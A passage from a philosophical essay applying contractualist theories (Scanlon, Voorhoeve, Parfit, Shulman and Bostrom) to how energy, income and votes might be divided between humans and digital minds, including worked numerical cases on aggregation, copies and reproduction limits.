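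Equal division wins under the square root only because the table leaves out intermediate divisions. If any division is possible, the best one under the square root gives the human about 18 units and the mind about 82. The human's complaint against that division is 1.92, while the mind's complaint against equal shares is 3.53. The next table shows the human's share of the 100 units when every division is available and the parties choose the one with the greatest total moral value. Its last row uses leximin, which equalises their welfare.

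| Moral value of welfare w | Human's units if the mind is 10 times as efficient | Human's units if the mind is 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Square root of w | 17.7 | 0.99 |
| Logarithm of w | 50 | 50 |
| −1/w | 82.3 | 99.0 |
| Leximin | 99.0 | 99.9999 |

As the priority given to the worse off increases, the human's share rises from almost nothing to almost everything. Under the last two measures, the mind's efficiency reduces its share, because it can live well on very little.

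### Choosing between the curves

Someone who uses welfare itself must believe that a gain matters equally whoever receives it. That may be right, but it drops half of the Complaint Model, because a person's complaint no longer depends on how badly off she is.

Voorhoeve uses the square root only as an illustration. It implies that a unit of welfare matters half as much to someone who is four times as well off. Under equal division, the mind's welfare is ten times the human's, so a unit of its welfare matters about a third as much. But the mind also gets ten times as much welfare from the next unit of energy, so its claim to that unit is about three times as strong as the human's. Someone might defend the square root as a compromise between caring about how much people gain and how badly off they are, but that defence supports only the general shape of the curve, not the square root in particular.

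With the logarithm, a unit of welfare matters a tenth as much to someone ten times as well off, which cancels the mind's advantage exactly. Justifying this requires the view that doubling anyone's welfare is equally important, whatever level they start from. That view is attractive if welfare means something like the success of a life by its own standards, but less so if it means years of life or hours without pain. A fall from 1 to 0.1 would count for as much as a fall from 1,000 to 100, and anyone reduced to zero would have an infinite complaint. A being barely capable of feeling could then block any principle that left it with nothing, however much others would lose.

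Both curves also require a zero point for welfare. Adding 100 to every welfare figure would leave plain losses unchanged but would change every complaint measured with a square root or a logarithm. The square root, like plain welfare, also requires a common scale for humans and digital minds. The logarithm does not, because it depends only on the ratios between a party's own welfare levels, and measuring that party's welfare in different units leaves those ratios unchanged.

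Justifying principles to each person does not by itself settle which curve to use. A contractualist who chose the logarithm because it gives equal shares would be assuming the conclusion. It is better to test each curve on human-only cases, such as Jack's, before applying it to the digital mind. Most people would probably reject both ends of the table, because they would not let one person's enormous gain justify leaving another with almost nothing, or make Ann give up her view so that the worst-off person could gain a single unit.

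### Nine hundred patients on an island

Voorhoeve argues that we should reject the Complaint Model, mainly for a reason unrelated to super-beneficiaries. In his example, 900 people living along the coast of a circular island have a disease that worsens steadily and kills after 1,000 days. A treatment halts the disease permanently but doesn't undo the damage. The rescuers start from the centre and can drive only clockwise around the coast, treating one person a day.

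They can take one of two roads to the coast, Alpha or Omega. If they take Alpha, patient One gets treatment on day 1, Two on day 2, and so on until Nine Hundred gets it on day 900. If they take Omega, Nine Hundred gets treatment first, on day 2, then One on day 3, and so on until the last patient gets it on day 901.

Omega shortens Nine Hundred's wait by 898 days and lengthens everyone else's by 2. Nine Hundred's complaint against Alpha is therefore 449 times as large as anyone's complaint against Omega, so Omega is the better choice under the Complaint Model. But Omega moves Nine Hundred from the back of the queue to the front and makes every place in the queue worse. The waits range from 1 to 900 days on Alpha and from 2 to 901 days on Omega, so the healthiest patient on Omega is worse off than the healthiest on Alpha, and the same is true at every rank down to the last.

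One could try to repair the model by letting complaints add up. The philosopher David Brink proposed that many smaller complaints should outweigh a larger one if they are close enough to it in size. That doesn't help here, because 2 days is far less than 898. Adding up all the complaints does give the right answer, since 899 people losing 2 days each makes 1,798 days, which is more than 898. But the distribution with the smallest sum of complaints is always the one with the greatest total moral value, so this approach always chooses the same distribution as prioritarianism, which doesn't need complaints.

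Voorhoeve also doubts that any better way of counting losses will be found. He changes the example so that a third road reaches Nine Hundred on day 1, One on day 2, and everyone else a day later than Alpha does. Both roads involve the same waits, from 1 to 900 days, but assign them to different patients. People he asked disagreed about whether Nine Hundred's enormous loss is a reason to prefer the new road. He then supposes that One's disease progresses twice as fast after the first day. The new road now makes one place in the queue worse and none better, and he thinks Nine Hundred has no claim to that road being chosen. Since it is pure luck who could have which place, he concludes that people should compare the places themselves and ignore who moves between them.

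If he is right, the digital mind cannot appeal to the size of its loss as such. But comparing places does not settle the hundred-unit case either. Moving from equal division to 1–99 lowers the worse-off party's welfare from 71 to 10 and raises the better-off party's from 707 to 995, so the answer again depends on how much priority the worse off should have.

With three or more parties, the Complaint Model's choices can also go round in a circle, as the Norwegian economist Bertil Tungodden argued. Voorhoeve gives an example with three people and three distributions, in which the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. He does not think this is irrational, because a person's loss depends on the alternative. But it means that nobody can narrow the options by discarding the loser of each pair. In a division among humans, animals and several kinds of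 digital mind, adding or removing one option could change which of the others wins.

### Grey's organ and the value of security

The comparison so far has covered only what each party gains or loses from a particular division, which Scanlon argues in his 2025 paper is too narrow. He is responding to Parfit's criticism of the Greater Burden Claim, Parfit's name for the view that you cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

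In Parfit's example, Grey could give White one of his organs, which would take a few years from Grey's life and add many more to White's. Most people think this would be admirable but not a duty. Yet White seems to have a much stronger objection to a principle that lets Grey keep the organ than Grey has to one that makes him give it up. The same reasoning would apply to money, property, time and effort, so people would have to give up anything that would benefit someone else significantly more.

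Scanlon replies that White should consider what life would be like under the principle he wants. If people must give up an organ whenever someone else would gain more from it, White can keep Grey's organ only until another patient comes along who would gain more, so he can't count on any particular number of extra years. That makes the benefit worth much less to him, while everyone loses the security of keeping their own organs. Scanlon therefore thinks White's reason for rejecting Grey's entitlement is insufficient, though he accepts that others may disagree.

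He compares White's mistake to that of the person in Kant's example who wants to borrow money on a false promise to repay it. The plan works only if people generally don't make such promises, since otherwise nobody would lend. Similarly, White wants to take an organ under a rule that would let others take it from him.

This reply does not excuse people from every duty to help. In Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees someone drowning in a pond, a general duty to rescue does not reduce the value of being rescued. Rescuers give up little, so people can reasonably reject a principle that would let the passer-by walk on.

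Scanlon acknowledges that wanting security against other people's demands may look selfish, although he requires people to weigh it against the security others would get from being able to count on help. A more awkward problem he acknowledges is that it seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but the explanation for this depends on how the competing reasons for security compare, which is much less obvious.

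### When the roles never reverse

Scanlon relies on the fact that Grey and White could easily have been in each other's positions. Under a general rule about organs, each person might need one and might have to give one. In the hundred-unit case, however, if energy always goes to whoever gains most from it, the human always has to give it up to the digital mind.

This removes the strongest part of the reply to White. The digital mind's benefit is secure, since it can keep its 99 units indefinitely as long as no more efficient mind appears. The mind also need not fear that the human will use the rule against it. Parties to the test know their own circumstances, so the human cannot ask the mind to reason as though it might be human.

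The human still has an interest in security, which doesn't depend on the roles reversing. Under this rule, the human starts with about 1 unit and cannot rely on keeping even that. If the mind were upgraded to be a hundred times as efficient as the human, the human's share would fall to 0.01 of a unit. Nobody could plan a life that way, and the human gets nothing in return for the risk, whereas Grey could at least expect that the rule might one day save him.

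That is a strong objection, but it supports only a share that later claimants cannot take away, not a share of any particular size. A guarantee of 20 units would be as secure as a guarantee of 50. With 20 units guaranteed to the human, the human would have welfare of about 45 and the mind about 894. To justify 50 units rather than 20, the human would need another argument, such as one about fairness or about how badly off the human would be.

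The mind itself might side with the human. Shulman and Bostrom point out that economic pressure could lead people to erase obsolete digital minds very often and replace them with newer ones. If a successor ten times as efficient as the first mind arrives, the rule leaves the first mind with about 1 unit, and its welfare falls from 995 to about 100. A guaranteed 50 units would have kept its welfare at 707 throughout. The guarantee is better for the first mind if the successor arrives before the first mind has lived about 68 per cent of its life.

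A super-beneficiary that expects to be overtaken therefore has much the same reason as White to reject the rule. Since objections must be generic, one could describe its position as "the most efficient mind so far", and a mind can seldom count on keeping that position while people keep building new ones. But this argument fails if technology reaches a limit, because the last and most efficient mind would gain the most from the rule and would not risk being overtaken.

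Security also matters more to people who already have something than to people who want a share of something new. Grey has had his organ all his life and would suffer if he lost it. Nobody yet holds the energy of distant stars, so nobody has the same reason to object when it first goes to someone else. Most of the resources in a long-term division would likewise not yet be held by anyone. Once people have received a share and built their lives around it, they have the same reason as Grey to object to losing it, so the initial division matters a great deal.

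### How much contractualists demand

Even without super-beneficiaries, contractualism may require large sacrifices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Scanlon's Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Elizabeth Ashford derives a more stringent principle from the same reasoning. Giving away most of one's income and spare time to prevent an agonising death is a great sacrifice, but it is still much less bad than the death, so the giver seems unable to reject a principle that demands it.

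Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that contractualist duties to help people in need are currently not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones. She adds that a plausible utilitarianism would become considerably less demanding in a better world, whereas contractualism would remain extremely demanding in any world people could realistically bring about. If she is right, we cannot favor contractualism on the grounds that it leaves people more room for their own lives.

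García Gibson, in *Contractualismo, autonomía y pobreza extrema*, agrees with Ashford that some considerations of welfare take priority over autonomy. But he argues that if a person's freedom to pursue her own goals has any weight, duties to help cannot be maximally demanding. Applied to the digital mind, this argument would let the human keep something, without settling how much.

Scanlon thinks the theory's tendency to demand more of people may be one of its strengths. He suggests that when people think about famine and realise how little they would have to give up to help, they feel not only that suffering is bad but that they owe the victims more.

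Contractualists can distinguish a super-beneficiary from someone who is starving, because the Rescue Principle concerns very bad things that would happen to people. A fast digital mind that is about to stop forever would lose perhaps thousands of subjective years, and a human who could keep it running with a modest sacrifice should do so. But a mind whose welfare could rise from 707 to 995 does not need rescue. If people had to make sacrifices for every large gain that others could enjoy, they would have to keep making them without end for a super-beneficiary that could always use more energy.

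The mind could reply that losing a great good may be as serious as suffering a great harm. Dying at 40 instead of 80 is very bad even for someone who has lived well. So the distinction between need and gain does not remove the mind's claim, but it gives the human a reason not to treat 288 units of missing happiness like 288 units of misery. Anyone who accepts some priority for the worse off already has such a reason.

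### Giving humans a hundredth of one per cent

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people may not have to choose between humans and super-beneficiaries. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For an ordinary human, they think it may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

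They recommend the split partly to hedge against moral error and to avoid conflict. A contractualist has to ask whether anyone could reasonably reject it.

With only 100 units to divide, the human could certainly reasonably reject a share of 0.01 per cent. That share is 0.01 of a unit, which gives the human a welfare of 1, compared with 100 for having everything. Even a utilitarian would give the human almost a hundred times as much energy. On these welfare figures, the human's utilitarian share falls to 0.01 per cent only when the mind is about a hundred times as efficient as the human.

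Greater abundance helps, but the supply would have to grow 5,000 times, to 500,000 units, for 0.01 per cent of it to equal the 50 units that equal division now provides. If welfare continued to rise with the square root of energy, the human would still have only 1 per cent of the welfare that the whole supply could provide, however large it became. The claim that humans would get 90 per cent of what they want is therefore true only if human welfare levels off as energy increases. If 100 units could bring a human 90 per cent of the maximum welfare that energy could provide, a supply of a million units would make the claim true.

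In that world, the human's objection to the split is fairly weak, since a larger share could add only the last 10 per cent. The super-beneficiary may still object to giving up anything. Suppose a human needs 100 units to live for a year, and a fast mind gets one subjective year from every unit. Out of a million units, the split gives the human one year and the mind 999,900, which is 100 fewer than the mind would have without the human. If we compare only the losses, the mind's 100 years outweigh the human's one, so the mind could reject even this compromise.

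Giving priority to the worse off changes the result. If moral value is the square root of years lived, the mind's complaint against the split is about 0.05 and the human's complaint against getting nothing is 1. The human's complaint remains stronger until each unit gives the mind about 400 subjective years. Beyond that point, a contractualist would need a steeper curve or an argument for a guaranteed minimum to protect the human. The argument from security could justify such a minimum, since a human with no assured share could not count on living through the next year.

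Animals could have an objection too, if trustees may speak for them. The three policies give shares only to humans and super-beneficiaries, so any resources for animals would have to come from one of those shares. When super-beneficiaries have nearly everything, the animals' trustee could point out that saving animals from starvation would require super-beneficiaries to give up very little.

Shulman and Bostrom present the compromise as attractive in advance, but acknowledge that the harder task is to stop one side from trampling the other afterwards. They also ask whether it would be morally permissible to carry out the compromise once super-beneficiaries exist. For a contractualist, a compromise that humans had agreed to earlier would bind a mind that came into existence later only if that mind could not reasonably reject it.

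The human could also reasonably reject a fixed percentage in favour of a fixed amount. If the supply fell from a million units to 100, a percentage would reduce the human's share from 100 units to 0.01, just when any loss would harm the human most. Guaranteeing the human enough for a decent life, or 0.01 per cent of the supply if that was more, would take almost nothing from the mind when supplies were plentiful but much more when they were scarce. The two would have a serious conflict to resolve only when supplies were scarce.

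## Weighing very large numbers of digital claimants

Most digital minds might gain no more from a year of life than a human does, but a great many of them could live on the energy one human uses. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A human therefore uses as much energy as 120 digital minds, and the energy for 50 years of human life would provide 6,000 years of digital life. For simplicity, suppose that all the claimants will die or stop running without the energy, and that a year of life is worth the same to each of them.

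### The same years shared among more or fewer minds

| What the human could gain | What the digital minds could gain | One mind's gain compared with the human's | Strongest individual claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 year for each of 10 minds | 12 times as large | Each mind's |
| 50 years | 1 year for each of 6,000 minds | One fiftieth as large | The human's |
| 50 years | 50 years for each of 120 minds | Equal | None |

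In every case the energy would give the minds 120 times as much life in total as it would give the human, so a utilitarian always favours the minds. Someone who compares individuals favours the ten minds over the human who would gain a month, but favours the human over the 6,000 minds. When 120 minds would each get 50 years, each mind's claim equals the human's, and it is unclear whether the number of minds should decide.

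An operator could create 6,000 minds instead of 120 without buying more computers or electricity. If it runs the same 120 minds for 50 years, each has a claim as strong as the human's. If it erases them every year and installs newer versions, 6,000 minds live for a year each, and the human's claim is 50 times as strong as any of theirs. If it runs 60 minds for 100 years each, every mind has a claim twice as strong as the human's. An operator that wanted the energy for its minds would therefore build a few long-lived ones, and anyone who wanted to keep that energy for humans would prefer rapid turnover.

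Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could produce rapid turnover anyway. They describe psychologically mature minds that could live for a long time but have very short life expectancies without a subsidy. They argue that if dying young is a large deprivation for someone who could have lived long, these minds could have an especially strong claim to more time.

This suggests a way to limit the operator's control, because the minds can object to the principle of yearly erasure itself. Each of the original 120 minds loses 49 years under it, and their replacements cannot complain about a rule against erasure, because they would never exist under that rule. The original minds could therefore reject yearly erasure, and their claims to the energy would again equal the human's.

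The argument does not help minds that really do wear out after a year. Like the mind designed to be anxious, they could object to their design only as members of a broad type, and only if durable minds would have taken few extra resources to make.

It is also harder to apply if all 6,000 minds already exist and each could live for 50 years. The operator could draw lots and run 120 of them for the full 50 years, giving each mind a 2 per cent chance of winning. If people discount objections by risk, that chance is worth one year. Otherwise, the winners' claims are as strong as the human's.

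### Whether numbers can break a tie

Contractualists usually discuss equal claims using a rescue case. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock, and anyone left behind will drown. Most people think the lifeguard should save the five.

The American philosopher John Taurek disagreed. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, summarises Taurek's argument that the lifeguard should toss a fair coin, because people get equal concern and respect only if each has an equal chance of being saved. The individualist restriction seems to give the same answer. Each of the five can object to drowning, but so can the lone swimmer, and none of the five can add the other four deaths to her own complaint.

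In 1998 Scanlon tried to avoid this result with a tie-breaking argument. A coin toss is clearly fair when there is one swimmer on each rock. If the lifeguard also tosses a coin when there are five on one rock and one on the other, each of the five can complain that the lifeguard is ignoring her presence. Her presence ought to make some difference, and it can do so only by breaking the tie in favour of her rock.

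Otsuka replied that this does not identify any individual with a sufficient objection. Each of the five has a personal reason to want to be saved, but the lone swimmer's reason is just as strong. The case for saving the five is stronger only if one considers them together, which the individualist restriction forbids.

Scanlon accepts this criticism in his 2025 paper. His new argument relies on his revised view that anyone rejecting a principle must consider all the opposing reasons, and it has two steps:

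- The lone swimmer cannot reasonably reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the five. Her reason and that of one of the five counterbalance each other, which leaves four reasons against rejecting the principle and none in favour.
- Any one of the five can reasonably reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the lone swimmer. Rejecting it would cost the lone swimmer her life but would also save the other four. One of those four counterbalances the lone swimmer, so nothing outweighs the objector's own reason to live.

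The four other swimmers reduce what would be lost by insisting on her objection, without making the objection stronger. Scanlon compares this to a father deciding whether to stay at work when his wife wants help at home and his daughter wants him to hear her practise. Nobody finds it odd that he adds up these two reasons to go home. A critic could still say that the larger group wins only because it is larger, but the objection belongs to one person, a feature Otsuka found missing from the earlier argument.

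In one case, a human wants energy that could instead keep 120 digital minds alive for 50 years. One mind's claim balances the human's, leaving 119 claims unopposed. Under Scanlon's revised view, the minds should therefore get the energy and the human should be left to die.

However, people can divide energy, whereas the lifeguard can't rescue part of a swimmer. Giving half the supply to the human and half to the 120 minds would provide each of them with 25 years. If the minds took everything instead, the human would lose 25 years and each mind would gain 25. The human would then have nothing, whereas each mind would still have 25 years under the split. Anyone who gives even slight priority to the worse off will therefore consider the human's objection to getting nothing stronger than any one mind's objection to the split.

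Whether this protects the human depends on whether slightly weaker claims can be added together. If moral value is the square root of years lived, the human's complaint against getting nothing is 5, and each mind's complaint against the equal split is about 2.1. Three of the 120 minds would then be enough to outweigh the human. So a human who would get 25 years under a strict comparison of individuals could get almost nothing if nearly equal claims are combined. An argument for a guaranteed minimum, such as the one from security, would then have to protect the human in place of the individualist restriction.

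Even when claims are exactly equal, not every additional claim should break the tie. Suppose the energy could give either a human or one digital mind 50 more years, and choosing the mind would also give a third party a moment of pleasure. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, discuss a similar case by Frances Kamm, in which one can save one person, or save another person and also cure a sore throat. They argue that one should toss a coin, because choosing on the basis of the sore throat would take away someone's fair 50 per cent chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh.

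### Parfit's cases about pain and length of life

Unequal claims are more difficult. Parfit's argument from Jack's case against the individualist restriction also appears in *On What Matters*, where the patient is called Blue. Two of the cases there have these figures:

| Case | Option | Blue | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three: days of pain | Do nothing | 100 | 10 |
| | Treat Blue | 0 | 10 |
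| | Treat the others | 100 | 0 |
| Six: age at death | Do nothing | 30 | 30 |
| | Treat Blue only | 70 | 30 |
| | Treat everyone | 35 | 35 |

In Case Three, a utilitarian would treat the others if there were more than ten of them. Most people would treat Blue. The individualist restriction also favors treating Blue, because 100 days of pain gives her a stronger objection than 10 days gives anyone else. As with Jack, Parfit thought the real reason to put Blue first was how badly off she would be without treatment.

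In Case Four, Blue and all the others each face 100 days of pain, and the doctors can either spare Blue all 100 days or spare everyone 10 days. Parfit thought it clearly false that Blue should get all the relief no matter how many others there were. He makes the same point about years of life in Case Six, which has the same figures as his example about Jack.

The choice between the human and the 6,000 minds looks more like Case Six than Case Three, because everyone will die or stop without the energy. If the human took enough for one year, the rest would give 5,880 minds a year each. The human could object to losing 49 years under this division, while each mind could object to losing one year if the human kept all the energy. Under the individualist restriction, the human keeps everything. Parfit would say that thousands of minds are as badly off as the human and that this should count in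 their favor.

If the minds were certain to live for 50 years anyway, and the energy would add only one year to each of their lives, the choice would be closer to Case Three. The human would then be far worse off than any of them. How far to protect the human therefore depends on both how many minds there are and what they would have without this energy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One is to accept the result in Case Six and deny that it is clearly false. Parfit relied on intuitions about invented cases, and contractualists can say that he had those intuitions because he was already inclined to add up benefits. This reply is not very convincing, because many people without a utilitarian theory would also rather give five more years to each of a million people than forty more years to one person.

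Another reply is that the strength of an objection need not be proportional to the loss behind it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. A contractualist can say that both fates are so bad that the complaints are effectively equal, and then use the number of people to break the tie. A utilitarian will answer that a day of agony is just as terrible when it comes at the end of a century of agony. This reply also cannot justify treating one year as equal to 49.

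Scanlon has also defended the restriction by arguing, in reply to Parfit, that contractualism would demand much more of people if they could object on impersonal grounds. This would be a serious problem with digital minds, because a growing population could keep adding small claims until the human had nothing left.

Parfit's remedy of adding up benefits while giving priority to the worse off removes the problem in Case Six, but it may not protect Blue in Case Three. If her relief counts for, say, five times as much as other people's, and each of them would be spared a tenth as many days, then 51 of them outweigh her. Nojoumian, in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, notes that some ways of giving priority to the worse off permit extreme aggregation and others forbid it to an extreme degree. The priority view therefore does not determine how many minds it takes to outweigh a human.

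In a 2025 paper, Scanlon moves some way towards Parfit by allowing many lesser reasons to counterbalance a weightier one, although people would first have to know how many. If a hundred claims to one year counterbalance one claim to 50 years, any one of the 6,000 minds can reject leaving the energy with the human, because other minds' claims cancel the human's and that mind's own claim remains. If no number of one-year claims would be enough, the human keeps the energy. Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh fewer large ones.

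He adds that whether a reason is relevant to a decision depends on more than its size. In his earlier example of Jones and the television broadcast, the company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken their money. That expectation would matter if the company were scheduling maintenance, which it should do when few people are watching. But Jones's pain removes the company's obligation to keep the broadcast going, so there are no broken promises to add up. Similarly, an operator might owe 6,000 minds the hour of entertainment it had promised them, but not if providing it meant letting a human die.

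### Adding only the claims that are strong enough

Limited aggregation is a rule for which claims may be added together. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the common judgments that it is better to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden than to save one person from death, and better to save one person from death than to spare any number of people a very minor harm. He explains both with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the claims on the other side, and one should satisfy the greatest total of claims that count.

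Parfit notes that Scanlon had already suggested in 1998 that numbers could matter when one burden was not much smaller than another. Voorhoeve justifies excluding much smaller claims by appealing to each person's own point of view. According to Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, the idea is that nobody may prefer saving her own finger to saving someone else's life. By this standard, a mind could hardly insist on one extra hour if a human would lose 50 years of life as a result. The 6,000 years would give about 53 million minds an hour each, but none of their claims would count.

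One year is harder to classify. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the human's, which means at least five years of life. If the 6,000 years are split among 1,200 minds, each gets five years, all the claims count, and the minds win by 6,000 years to 50. With one more mind, each gets slightly less than five years, none of the claims count, and the human wins. An operator could therefore reverse the decision by adding or removing a single mind. Discounting weaker claims gradually would avoid the sudden jump, but the operator would still influence the outcome by choosing how long its minds lived.

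The philosopher Joe Horton has argued that limited aggregation faces a more basic problem. Hart explains it with hospital wards. He assumes that claims can add up against claims one or two levels more serious, but not three:

1. death;
2. paraplegia;
3. loss of a limb;
4. loss of a finger.

Two claims at any level match one at the level above, so four lost limbs match a death.

A hospital can help only one of two wards, one where a man is dying and another where a thousand people will each lose a finger. Lost fingers cannot count against a death, so the hospital should save the man. Now a hundred people facing paraplegia join his ward, and five people who will each lose a limb join the other. Under some versions of limited aggregation, the hospital should switch to the second ward, because the five lost limbs outweigh the death and the thousand lost fingers then outweigh the hundred cases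 of paraplegia. Yet the dying man's ward gained more patients, with more serious conditions. Hart agrees that this result is devastating and rejects any version that leads to it.

The versions that keep saving the dying man's ward have a different problem. Taken separately, five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if the hospital merges the two losing wards and merges the two winning wards, the combined losing wards outweigh the combined winning wards, although no patient's condition has changed. Horton thought people could avoid this problem only by accepting the other one. Hart shows that they cannot avoid it at all, because pairing the same patients differently also changes which groups win. The death then outweighs the thousand fingers, and the hundred cases of paraplegia outweigh the five limbs.

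Hart thinks this is acceptable because claims affect one another's relevance. A football team can be better in every position and still lose because the other side plays better together. Similarly, a claim to keep a finger can count against a claim to avoid paraplegia, but stop counting when somebody's life is also at stake. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives considerable power to whoever decides which claims to consider together. A council might divide energy and land differently if it settled both at once than if it settled them separately.

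Dividing a decision over time can have a similar effect. Suppose energy provides comfort, not survival, and 120 new digital minds replace the old ones each year. In any single year, the human's claim to a comfortable year competes with an equal claim from each of the 120 minds, so the minds' greater number breaks the tie. After 50 of these decisions, the human has had no comfortable years. If everyone had considered all 50 years at the outset, the human's claim would have been 50 times as strong as any mind's. Scanlon's point that small sacrifices add up under a standing rule supports considering the years together.

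Horton also objects to partial aggregation by appealing to risk and repeated decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, argues that risk is not essential to the objection and that partial aggregation really conflicts with certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with common intuitions about options that are on a par and about people's freedom not to do what would be best. If Wu is right, defenders of partial aggregation need not give it up merely because a series of decisions has a result that nobody would have chosen at the start. People dividing a resource over thousands of years would still need to decide whether to judge each year separately.

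### Barry and the number of objectors

Barry often appeals to how many people would object, so numbers have a less controlled role in his version of the test than in Scanlon's. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial*, John Horton (not Joe Horton) notes that Barry did not acknowledge this difference.

Scanlon's later revision reduces the difference but does not remove it. He counts the reasons that bear on one person's objection, and many of them may turn out to be irrelevant. Simply counting objectors does not exclude irrelevant reasons, so a company that could copy a digital mind a million times could produce a million objections to any division it disliked.

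Barry's test rules out benefiting 95 per cent of people at the expense of the rest, so a digital majority could not leave humans with nothing merely because it was large. But it is then hard to see why the number of objectors matters in his theory, unless it is only evidence that an objection does not depend on one person's peculiar tastes. A million copies of one mind would be poor evidence of that, since they would all share the same tastes.

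### When a copy is a separate claimant

Adding up the claims of copies requires knowing how many claimants there are. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact or nearly exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the person copied.

The answer greatly affects how long the human can live. If the 120 minds are separate individuals, dividing the energy equally gives everyone 25 years. If they are exact copies that together make up one person, only one of them needs to run, and the human and that person could each live for about 49.6 years. The same question applies to the operator that replaces its minds every year. If each replacement is almost identical to its predecessor, a series of 50 might be one mind that lives for 50 years, and its claim would equal the human's.

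Contractualists can make progress on how to count digital copies without a complete theory of personal identity, because their test depends on who would have a reason to object. Two copies that start out identical soon have different experiences. After a year, one may have its own friends and unfinished work, which it would lose if someone erased it, even if the other copy kept running. It then seems to have its own objection to being erased. Copies that never diverge have a weaker case for being separate claimants, because stopping one would not end any experience or project that the others did not share. The claim that two identical lives contain twice as much good as one is about total value, and does not by itself give anyone a personal objection.

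If this is right, making a thousand copies just before a vote or a division of energy should not immediately create a thousand full claims, though each copy could gain a full claim after living a separate life for long enough.

### An equal basic income and a doubling population

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the practical effect with universal basic income, which many people have proposed as a response to unemployment caused by advanced AI. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do, their numbers could soon exhaust its funding.

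Suppose a fund provides 240,000 units of energy a year, and a human needs 120 to survive while a digital mind needs 1. A thousand humans sharing the fund equally would get 240 each, twice what they need. Then one digital mind joins, and the number of digital minds doubles every month. After ten months there are 1,024 digital minds, and an equal share has fallen to about 119 units, which is less than a human needs. After 18 months there are about 262,000, and an equal share is less than the 1 unit a digital mind needs.

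Paying everyone only what they need to survive delays the problem. The thousand humans use half the fund, and the other half supports 120,000 digital minds, a number the copies would pass in the seventeenth month. Distributing the income according to how much benefit it brings would be worse for humans because, as Shulman and Bostrom observe, the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human. Humans might not be able to make up the difference by working, since competition from copies could push wages down to the cost of running a digital mind.

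One solution is to pay the income only to humans. A digital mind that stopped running for lack of one unit could reasonably object, especially if humans were living comfortably. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether communities may favour their own members, as states do when they help their own citizens before poorer foreigners. They note that this would not exclude digital minds that had joined the community, for example as advisers or factory workers. They also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans.

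Limiting reproduction is easier for a contractualist to defend, since minds that never exist cannot object. Existing digital minds would also have reason to support a limit, because every new claimant reduces their share. The main objection would come from a mind that wanted to copy itself. Its reason may resemble a human's reason for wanting children, and a total ban would be hard to justify to it. But its reason for wanting a thousandth copy is weak compared with others' reason for wanting enough to live on.

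### Bonds, quotas and shared votes

Such restrictions would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans today. Shulman and Bostrom therefore ask what humans would accept if they could reproduce as easily as digital minds. Suppose people could pour garden debris into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. At one every five minutes, a household could have more than 100,000 children a year. Societies would probably impose limits, because even a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system. If humans would accept such limits for themselves, Shulman and Bostrom argue, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

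This test suits contractualism because the reason for a limit does not depend on the material a mind runs on, so the limit applies to anyone who can reproduce at that rate. It also requires people to consider the rule from both sides, since a human who could make copies might benefit from doing so and might equally suffer from other people's copying. But a rule that people would accept is not quite the same as one that no one could reasonably reject, and people who imagine copying themselves may forget to imagine being one of the copies.

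A bond would require prospective parents to set aside enough to meet their offspring's needs. In the example above, supporting a mind for 50 years would take 50 units, less than half of what a human needs for one year. This would protect the income fund, but a rich mind could still create an enormous population while a poor one could not afford a single copy. The poor mind could object that its wish to reproduce matters as much as the rich one's. The copies might also object if the bond covered only bare survival while everyone else lived well.

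A quota would treat rich and poor alike, but its effect depends on whether copies get quotas too. If every mind may make one copy, generations stay the same size and the population grows steadily as long as nobody dies. If every mind may make two, each generation is twice as large as the last and the original problem returns. Denying copies any quota would stop the growth at once but would give them fewer rights than the minds they came from. The copies could reasonably prefer a rule that gave every mind an equal but smaller chance, such as a lottery for permits.

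Neither rule would by itself prevent a large digital majority from taking political control, including control of taxes and property rights. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. Someone with 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. This would stop people from winning elections by paying for more copies of themselves.

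The copies have the strongest objection to this rule. They did not decide how many of them there would be, yet each has a thousandth of another person's say in decisions that affect its life just as much. Human children do not get a fraction of their parents' votes. Given the principle that a being's origin does not affect its moral status, it is hard to justify giving a copy with years of its own experience so small a vote because of how someone made it.

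A shared vote is easier to justify for copies made shortly before an election, which have had little time to diverge from the original. Each copy's vote could grow as its life diverged, provided a quota limited the number of copies in the meantime. The quota would mostly burden the original, which could make fewer copies than it wanted. That seems fairer than letting it make as many as it likes and giving each of them almost no vote.

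## When every division can be rejected by someone

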